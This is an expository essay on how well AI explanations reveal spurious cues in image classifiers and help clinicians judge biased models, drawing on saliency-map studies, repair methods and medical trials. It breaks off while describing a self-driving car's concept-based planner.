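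Early successes in finding faults made engineers hopeful about explanations. Heat maps showed that one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. In a demonstration, LIME showed that another relied on snow in the background to recognise wolves. But the faults people have found don't show how many they missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant a fault and check whether the explanation reveals it.

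### Maps of a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, planted a fault in a network trained to recognise objects in photographs by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a saliency map that describes the model should have changed completely.

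Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM did not, however much of the network the researchers destroyed. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces a picture's outlines without using any model. Such a map would look the same if the network had learned nothing, yet an engineer might find it convincing because it outlines the bird neatly.

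For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird was still visible. Both methods multiply by brightness, so a black pixel gets a value of zero whatever the slope, and the outline of the picture shows through. The multiplication can also hide a fault. If the tag pixel in the two-pixel X-ray is black, it gets a value of zero, although the score is more sensitive to it than to the lung.

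In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted the strokes of handwritten digits, as if the network had learned to recognise digits from them.

These tests can rule out a method, but passing them doesn't show that the method works, because a map may change when someone destroys the whole network and still fail to reveal that the network relies on a hospital tag.

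### Faults in the data, the model and the input

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted more realistic faults. They tested 15 feature attribution methods, mostly on a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. They compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

To plant the first fault, a spurious cue, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then sorted 97% of empty backgrounds into "bird" or "dog", so it had certainly learned the cue. The explanation maps showed this fairly well. Their similarity to a reference based on each method's own map of the empty background was between 0.78 and 0.98. Against a stricter reference, with all the weight on the background and none on the animal, 13 methods scored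 between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored below 0.1.

The maps were little help with the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. The map of a mislabelled image was much the same as it would have been with the correct label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.
- **Damaged weights.** When they replaced learned weights with random ones in another network, several methods related to guided backpropagation again produced unchanged maps.
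- **Unfamiliar input.** They gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothes (0.70), although the two ranked the pixels in completely unrelated orders.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's answers and one of three kinds of map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Sound models got median ratings of 3 or 4. Models trained with wrong labels got 1 or 2, but mostly because the testers noticed the wrong answers. They paid little attention to the maps.

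For the model with a spurious background, the median recommendation rating was 2 with two kinds of map and 3 with the third. Most testers said that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that users failed to identify defective models from the maps. That seems slightly harsh, since a median of 2 is a recommendation against selling, but many testers did see the evidence and not act on it.

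### A tag that nobody mentioned

The testers were looking at a background that filled most of the picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder, hypothetical case. A hospital gives an engineer a trained model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital tag.

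Researchers planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The hand model estimated the patient's stage of growth, and the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To test whether a model relied on the tag, the researchers pasted it onto images that the model had placed in other categories and measured how often the answer changed to "pre-puberty". They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

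The similarity scores for gradient maps, with the tag as the cue, were as follows. The ideal map marks the tag and nothing else.

| Images | Tagged image, faulty model: similarity to the ideal map | Tagged image, sound model: similarity to the ideal map | Untagged image: similarity between the faulty and sound models' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
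| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

An engineer who suspects the tag can get a map of a tagged image, and if the model is faulty, the map will usually mark the tag. But a marked tag is not reliable evidence of a fault. The second column of scores shows that maps of sound models marked the tag almost as strongly, and slightly more strongly for the dog photographs, although those models ignored it. A conspicuous tag's sharp edges may be enough to make it stand out. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

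An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps for those images would not alert her. The last column could be read more hopefully, since scores below 0.4 mean that the maps of the faulty and sound models looked quite different. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of faulty and sound models, and concludes that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. But the engineer has no sound model for comparison, so she can't tell that her model's maps are unusual. Even if she could, the difference wouldn't lead her to the tag.

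The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model's score is to a concept, such as stripes, which the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only for medically relevant concepts, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to distinguish.

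In a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, participants rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. In the unwarned group, people who saw only the faulty model's answers gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations gave it a 3, so they were less confident in the model but didn't reject it. In the warned group, only people who saw TCAV explanations rejected the model, with a median of 2. People who were warned but saw no explanations still gave it a 4.

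An engineer who already suspects a fault hardly needs a saliency map to confirm it. She can use the counterfactual test that the researchers used to check their own models, pasting the tag onto other images and counting how many answers change. This directly measures the tag's effect, which a map can only suggest. Explanations would be more valuable for discovering faults, because she can't paste in a tag that she hasn't thought of, but they did worst at discovery.

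### Faults that explanations did help to find

The experiments may understate what a determined engineer can do. If a tag appears on every training image in one category, she can make maps for thousands of training images, including tagged ones, and look for a pattern.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) partly automates this search. It makes a heat map for every image, compares each pair of maps, and groups the similar ones. If the maps for 300 horse photographs all have a bright spot in the same corner, they form their own group, and someone who opens a few of those photographs will notice the copyright tag. The size of the group also shows that the model relies on the tag repeatedly, which would not be clear from a single map.

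In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) combined similar tools into a cycle of finding a cue, locating it in the images, correcting the model and testing it again. They applied it to models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and models that estimate bone age. The cycle revealed cues they had planted and cues that were already in the data. This is the best case for post-hoc tools, because an expert examines many explanations at once, asks whether the marked feature makes medical sense, and then checks any suspicion on the model itself.

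Even this approach has trouble with subtle cues. Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on nine sets of images with known cues and couldn't get usable groups in four of them. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the whole background, but failed when the cue was the sex of the person in a photograph, which the images show through a combination of hair, chin, make-up and other details. In the worst case, only 20% of the images it placed in a small group belonged there. Automatic sorting mostly failed, so the researchers drew the groups by hand, and they doubted that anyone who didn't already know the cue would have got the same results.

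Where SpRAy failed to find the planted cue, it still picked out two possible cues that Delzer and Bender had not planned. In microscope images of tissue, it missed a slight colour difference between images from two hospitals but separated out images with a black bar across them. The bar occurred in only one category. In photographs of faces, it grouped people by background colour, which also seemed to be linked to the category by accident. Delzer and Bender had no labels with which to test either cue.

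### Naming concepts instead of marking pixels

A heat map can mark a tag in the corner, but it can't easily show a cue that is spread over the whole image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants such cues by tinting entire pictures. Many newer tools therefore try to name what a model has learned. They produce a list of concepts for the user to read, whereas TCAV relies on the user to suggest them.

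*S²COPE* (2026) generates such a list from the images. In a test on almost 30,000 photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches happen to be associated with harmless lesions, it produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" without being told about the patches. A dermatologist would immediately see that these concepts have nothing to do with cancer.

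Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, look inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers call these patterns sparse features, although they are not inputs to the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to look for spurious cues in a model that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The researchers ensured that their model had this fault by training it on 576 patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 who had neither.

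Their sparse autoencoder had 12,288 patterns. They kept the 120 that best separated the two categories and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each one and score from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It gave high scores to 38, including several that marked drains, others that marked heart monitor wires, and one that marked text at the edge of the image. No one had labelled the drains for it, but they had told it to look for medical equipment.

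A sparse autoencoder can separate "oblique tube across the chest" from everything else, but someone still has to know that a tube is a treatment and not a sign of the disease. The engineer in the 2022 paper may not have known what belongs on a knee X-ray. A language model can supply some of that knowledge, and it also saves people the time and tedium of reading 120 descriptions.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to identify spurious cues without any human judgement. It defines a spurious cue as a concept that the model relies on for a category but that rarely occurs with that category in unbiased images. It reports examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a standard image model. The method needs a set of images free of the bias, which a hospital with one scanner may not have. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend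 and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a network for components tied to spurious cues and traces them to the training images responsible.

Readers have reasons to be careful with these lists. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the detectors researchers train to recognise a concept inside a model can themselves rely on spurious correlations. A detector labelled "chest drain" might instead respond to something that often appears beside drains. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders looked promising for spotting spurious cues in language models, but that simpler methods did about as well. *Position* (2025) replies that these tools are better for discovering unknown concepts than for working with known ones, and the skin and chest examples fit that view.

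So discovery does seem to have improved since 2022, at least for cues that are easy to describe in a few words. An engineer can now get a readable list that includes the faulty cue without having suggested it. But the researchers in the skin and chest studies knew in advance which cue a good tool should find. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested its method more thoroughly than most by planting a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images. Its concept scores closely tracked the models' growing reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two collections of images. This is good evidence that the scores are faithful. Repeating the 200-person study with people who have these lists but no warning would give better evidence that the lists lead to discoveries, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

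### Five ways to repair the model

Once the engineer knows the cue, she has to get rid of the model's reliance on it. She can't set a term to zero, as the doctors could with asthma, because the cue has no term of its own. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs:

1. **Rebalance the data.** Take equal numbers of images with and without the cue from each category, and retrain only the last layer of the network.
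2. **Weight the worst group.** Retrain the whole network, giving extra weight to whichever group of images it currently does worst on.
3. **Remove an internal direction.** Find how the network's internal numbers change when the cue is present, and cancel that change in every image.
4. **Penalise reliance.** Retrain the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that change.
5. **Generate and relabel.** Alter each image until the model changes its answer, and ask an expert whether the right thing has changed. If the answer went from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark got darker, add the altered image to the training data with its old label, "not smiling", and retrain.

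The researchers made the task hard on purpose. In half of the planted sets, the cue matched the category in 98% of the images. In the other half, it matched in 98% of the images for only one category, and half of the other category's images had the cue. Each of the rarest groups had only eight training images. The follicle images came from a real medical collection in which size was a natural cue. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but doctors classify follicles by their layers of cells.

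The table shows average accuracy over four groups (each category with and without the cue). A model that relies entirely on a cue tied to both categories scores about 50%.

| Task and cue | No repair | Rebalance | Weight worst group | Remove direction | Penalise | Generate and relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
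| Smiling; watermark | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital colour, tied to both categories | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital colour, tied to one category | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The last three repairs use explanation techniques, and on eight of the nine sets one of these three came first. Generating and relabelling images was best on six. Bender helped to develop that method. The "expert" in these experiments was a second model trained on unbiased data, so a hospital would need either such a model or a lot of a doctor's time. The researchers also helped the other four repairs by giving them the correct cue label for the images.

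Rebalancing did badly partly because it had only eight images per group. The network had already memorised them all, so it could learn nothing more from them. For the follicles, rebalancing had 93 images per group and came second.

Some repairs lowered accuracy for the people the model already served worst. When hospital colour was tied to one category, generating and relabelling left average accuracy unchanged but cut accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. In another version of the smiling task, weighting the worst group raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. Removing a direction also affects images that never contained the cue, and may remove useful information.

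A repair based on a poor diagnosis can leave the model less accurate than no repair. When the researchers took the cue labels for the follicles from SpRAy, the penalty lowered average accuracy to 68.8%, below the unrepaired model's. With the correct labels, it had raised accuracy to 79.8%. The engineer would also have trouble noticing the harm, because her validation images contain the same bias. In the planted sets, only two validation images came from each rare group.

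### When the cue comes back

The penalty uses the same idea as a saliency map. Let *z* be the network's internal numbers for an image, *s* the score it calculates from them, and *v* the direction in which *z* moves when the cue appears. Training then minimises:

$$\text{task error}+\lambda\,\bigl(\nabla s(z)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The term in brackets is the slope of the score along the cue's direction, so it measures sensitivity to the whole cue rather than to a single pixel. The engineer chooses *λ*, the strength of the penalty.

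Fel and colleagues tested several penalties of this kind on pictures of birds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the network could learn the training labels from either the bird or the background. They found the direction *v* from 64 other birds, each pasted onto both backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. This is impressive because the training set contained no counterexamples, which made rebalancing impossible.

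But when the researchers kept *v* fixed, training moved the information about the background into a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They had to recalculate *v* during training. Doing so every 50 steps was frequent enough to keep up, and accuracy in the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

After the researchers used one method to remove the direction in the middle of the network, a simple detector could no longer find the background there. A more complex detector still found it almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98, and simple detectors could find it again two layers later. An engineer who checked her repair with only that first detector would have thought the information was gone.

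The gains on medical images were smaller. In the skin study, the researchers used the concepts to filter out images with coloured patches and retrained the part of the system that makes the final decision. Before the repair, adding a patch to a correctly classified image of a cancer made the model get it wrong 74.9% of the time. Afterwards, it still did so 59.9% of the time. The filter had missed about a sixth of the images with patches, and the rest of the system was unchanged.

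For collapsed lungs, the model got 33.3% of the worst group right after ordinary training and 56% after training on balanced data. Several, but not all, of the penalties based on patterns picked out by the language model achieved at least 56%. Finding the cue required no drain labels, though the researchers used such labels to choose the settings. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is also little better than chance on a yes-or-no question. The repair stopped the model from relying on the drain, but the model had not learned to recognise a collapsed lung well enough without it.

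## Clinicians advised by a biased model

An engineer looking for a spurious cue can examine thousands of X-rays and rerun the model as often as she likes, but a doctor using the finished model has to decide whether to believe a single prediction about one patient's X-ray. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. If this works, doctors will catch errors that the engineers missed.

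Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. They showed about half of the clinicians heat maps that should have exposed the bias.

### Nine patients with respiratory failure

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Their median age was 34. In an online survey, they read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep up with the body's needs. Each description included the patient's symptoms, physical examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether each of three conditions was causing the respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and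 chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

The study presented clinicians with nine patients, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. It gave no AI advice for the first two, AI predictions for the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague for the last. Three of the AI predictions came from a sound model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with every AI prediction and the other 231 to see only the predictions.

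One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that researchers trained the model to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Another model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

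The heat maps were saliency maps laid over the X-rays. For a patient with pneumonia, the sound model's map highlighted an area of the lung that a doctor would examine. The age model's map highlighted bones, which lose density in old age, and the map for the overweight patients highlighted body fat. The biased models' maps seem to have been faithful, since they highlighted what those models used. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected the clinicians to notice them.

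### Accuracy with sound and biased advice

The 95% confidence intervals in the table show the range of values that are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | | 68.3% to 77.8% (accuracy) |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
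| Biased model | 61.7% | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as sound advice raised it. The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss. With an interval from -2.7 to 7.2, that could easily be chance, though the maps may have helped somewhat. But even at the favourable end of the interval in the last row, clinicians who saw the maps with biased advice did almost five points worse than with no AI at all.

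It is hard to say whether these errors would be more or less serious on a hospital ward than in an online survey. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues expected time pressure to make them worse. But a doctor who used the same model for months might learn its tendencies, while these clinicians saw only three biased predictions each. The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and others might have understood the heat maps better.

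### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means following advice when one's own judgement would have been better, and under-reliance means ignoring advice that is better than one's own judgement. Most of the loss from biased advice came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist. One would expect this error if they were over-relying on a model that predicts pneumonia for every 80-year-old.

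To reject that prediction, a clinician had to notice that the map marked bone, remember that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was worthless for this patient, and then reach a diagnosis without it. Concluding that the prediction was worthless is probably the hardest step, because she might instead assume that the map was imprecise or that the software had detected something she couldn't see. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so they had little reason to suspect bias.

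It is much easier for an explanation to raise doctors' trust in a model than to help them reject its wrong advice. A coloured patch on an X-ray suggests that the computer has examined the image carefully, but the patch appears whether the prediction is right or wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the risk that persuasive explanations, even of incorrect advice, create unwarranted trust. If an explanation makes doctors follow all advice more often, they will do better with a good model and worse with a bad one. To protect doctors from a bad model, an explanation has to make them follow wrong advice less often.

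The trial did not show this paradox, since the heat maps did no measurable harm. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found a mild version of the paradox. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar parts of images from the training data. The last improvement was not significant. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model.

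Some of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations than without, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted which ones. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by accepting its estimates. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The clinicians had no training in estimating age this way, which makes it more surprising that they did not defer to the model more often.

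### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which might be easier to judge than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short text and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

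The group with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The ranges below arise because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

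| Form of advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists followed correct diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have helped more than a bare diagnosis mainly because the model gave more correct answers and radiologists accepted more of them. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favoured the reasoning.

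The list of five possible diagnoses was the clearest failure. Doctors are trained to compare several diagnoses, so the list should have encouraged doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it looked complete, so radiologists stopped considering other options. GPT-4 working alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

### Reviews of many studies

Reviews of the medical research disagree about how often explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But most of those studies compared doctors before and after they received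 help, which could include the model's predictions as well as the explanations. One of the successes, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included more than heat maps.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis not limited to medicine, people who received AI advice with explanations did better on average than people who received no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

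A review of experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. This may be because participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 of the review's experiments. In a typical one, participants had one session with about 30 cases and never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 included groups that got this feedback.

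When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval -0.48 to -0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval (-0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The difference makes sense, because a doctor can learn that highlighted bones mean a bad prediction only if she finds out which predictions were bad. But the comparison is between different experiments, none of which randomly assigned who got feedback. Feedback in a hospital may also be late or unclear, which Berger and colleagues note makes learning harder.

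### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations may also help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which people given explanations designed for this purpose over-relied less on the AI and performed better.

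A heat map on a chest X-ray offers little of this advantage. It shows the doctor where to look, but she still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the patient has pneumonia. Checking the model's answer therefore takes as long as doing the task without it, which gives a busy doctor a good reason to skip the check. It is much faster to check a program that warns her about a drug because the patient had an allergic reaction to it in 2019, and links to the entry. She can open the entry and confirm the reaction in seconds.

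Buijsman also cites an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who also received explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Easy access to right answers may have made them less watchful. But more information doesn't always help, since people who saw the apartment-price model's weights were worse at correcting its mistake.

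### The most an explanation could add

A trial that finds no benefit may have tested a poor explanation, or a good one that people failed to use, or a task in which there was nothing left to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of evidence occurs with each disease, and who always chooses the best action. With evidence *V*, this decision-maker's average score is:

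$$R_V=\mathbb E_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb E\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here *v* is the evidence in one case, *a* is an action such as treating the patient, *s* is the truth about the disease, and *u* is the score for taking that action when that is the truth. Let *X* be everything in the patient's file, ∅ no evidence about the individual patient, and *H* the decisions that doctors make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues then define three quantities:

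$$\text{theoretical value}=R_X-R_\varnothing$$

$$\text{value that people have missed}=R_X-R_H$$

$$\text{behavioural value}=\text{people's score with the explanation}-\text{their score without it}$$

The first two are limits on the possible gain, and only the third requires a trial of the explanation. A heat map is calculated from the X-ray and the prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who has both learns nothing from it. Anyone who expects the map to help is assuming that doctors miss something in the evidence they already have.

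In an invented example, a doctor decides whether to treat each of 100 patients for pneumonia, which 60 of them have. She scores one point for each correct decision. She sees the model's advice but not its heat maps. She treats 62 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia, and correctly leaves 28 others untreated, so she scores 78 points. For ten of the patients she treated, the heat map would have marked bone instead of lung, and only three of those ten have pneumonia.

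| Information used | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only the fact that 60 in 100 have pneumonia, so treat everyone | 60 |
| The doctor's decisions without heat maps | 78 |
| Her decisions, but without treatment for the ten patients whose maps mark bone | 82 |
| Everything in the files, used perfectly | 90 |
| The doctor's decisions in a trial with heat maps | 79 |

The theoretical value is 30 points, and the doctor has missed 12 of them. A simple rule about the maps would recover four. The information needed to recover the other eight is in the files, and a better explanation might help her find it. She gains only one point in the trial, so the maps contain useful information that she isn't using, and training might help. If she had already made 89 correct decisions without the maps, no explanation could have added more than one point, so a small gain in the trial would have been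 expected.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did badly without explanations. Heat maps that highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words the real maps highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between -2 and +1 points, and Guo and colleagues found that most of them contained almost no useful information that was missing from people's own judgements. The experimenters could have discovered this before running the trial by testing a few people without explanations.

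Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information can help a person decide whom to believe without revealing the answer. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about patients over 80 doesn't show whether such a patient has pneumonia, but it gives the doctor a reason to trust her own reading. In the Michigan trial, such a note might have worked better than a picture of highlighted bones.

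### Tested accuracy instead of explanation

Some ethicists and doctors go further and argue that medicine should ask for proof of accuracy instead of explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, so it makes little sense to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) called for "rigorous internal and external validation", which means testing a model on patients like those in its training data and on patients from elsewhere. They considered this a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

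The Michigan trial gives this view some support. Clinicians who were shown heat maps failed to notice a bias that a statistician could have found by comparing the model's errors for patients above and below 80. Jabbour recommended careful validation to identify biased models before hospitals use them. But validation can miss errors too. For example, accuracy tests would have missed the asthma error in the pneumonia model.

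Buijsman replies that patients are affected by the final decision, and an accurate model doesn't guarantee an accurate decision. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, while people without AI got 55.5%, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate AI than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman adds that institutions need reasons in order to correct mistakes, and that patients need them to take part in decisions about their own lives.

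The first part of this reply is convincing, but it doesn't follow that explanations will solve the problem. Buijsman admits that in experiments, feature scores and counterfactuals have improved people's decisions little or not at all. He thinks this is because current methods don't give people a real understanding of the model, and he expects better explanations to help. That may be true, but there is little evidence for it so far. He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate one that people can understand.

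His practical proposal depends less on better explanations than on giving AI a role in which nobody has to accept or reject its verdict. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a woman was referred for further tests if either of them flagged it. The radiologist never saw the AI's advice, so she could not over-rely on it. A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests would reduce the doctor's uncertainty, so she can use the test results to explain her diagnosis without mentioning the AI.

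A hospital could use the same approach for patients with respiratory failure. When the model flagged possible heart failure, it would recommend an ultrasound scan of the heart instead of giving a diagnosis. If it had flagged the patient only because of body fat, the scan would probably show a healthy heart, and the error would have led to one unnecessary scan.

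## A test car that stopped for no visible reason

A safety driver has about a second to react, so he can't gather more evidence before deciding whether to trust the software, as a doctor can by ordering an ultrasound. But he may spend weeks in the same test car, so an explanation he gets after the car stops can still prepare him for later stops.

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, built a system called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) to help people anticipate a car's mistakes, and tested it in a real vehicle. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final paper on September 2, 2026. While the car drives, a display lists concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", with a number for how strongly the software has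 detected each one.

### How the car chooses a path

The test car's planner first produces a set of candidate paths. A neural network converts each path, together with data about the surroundings, into a list of numbers called an encoding. In the original planner, a final layer turned each encoding into a single score, called a reward, and the car followed the path with the highest reward. People couldn't interpret the encodings, so they couldn't tell why one path scored higher than another.

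CW-Net sits between the encoding and the reward. A concept classifier uses the encoding to calculate a score for each concept, and a new reward layer calculates the reward from those concept scores alone. For surroundings *s* and candidate paths *τ*₁, *τ*₂ and so on, the planner chooses:

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau_i}\ R\bigl(C(E(s,\tau_i))\bigr)$$

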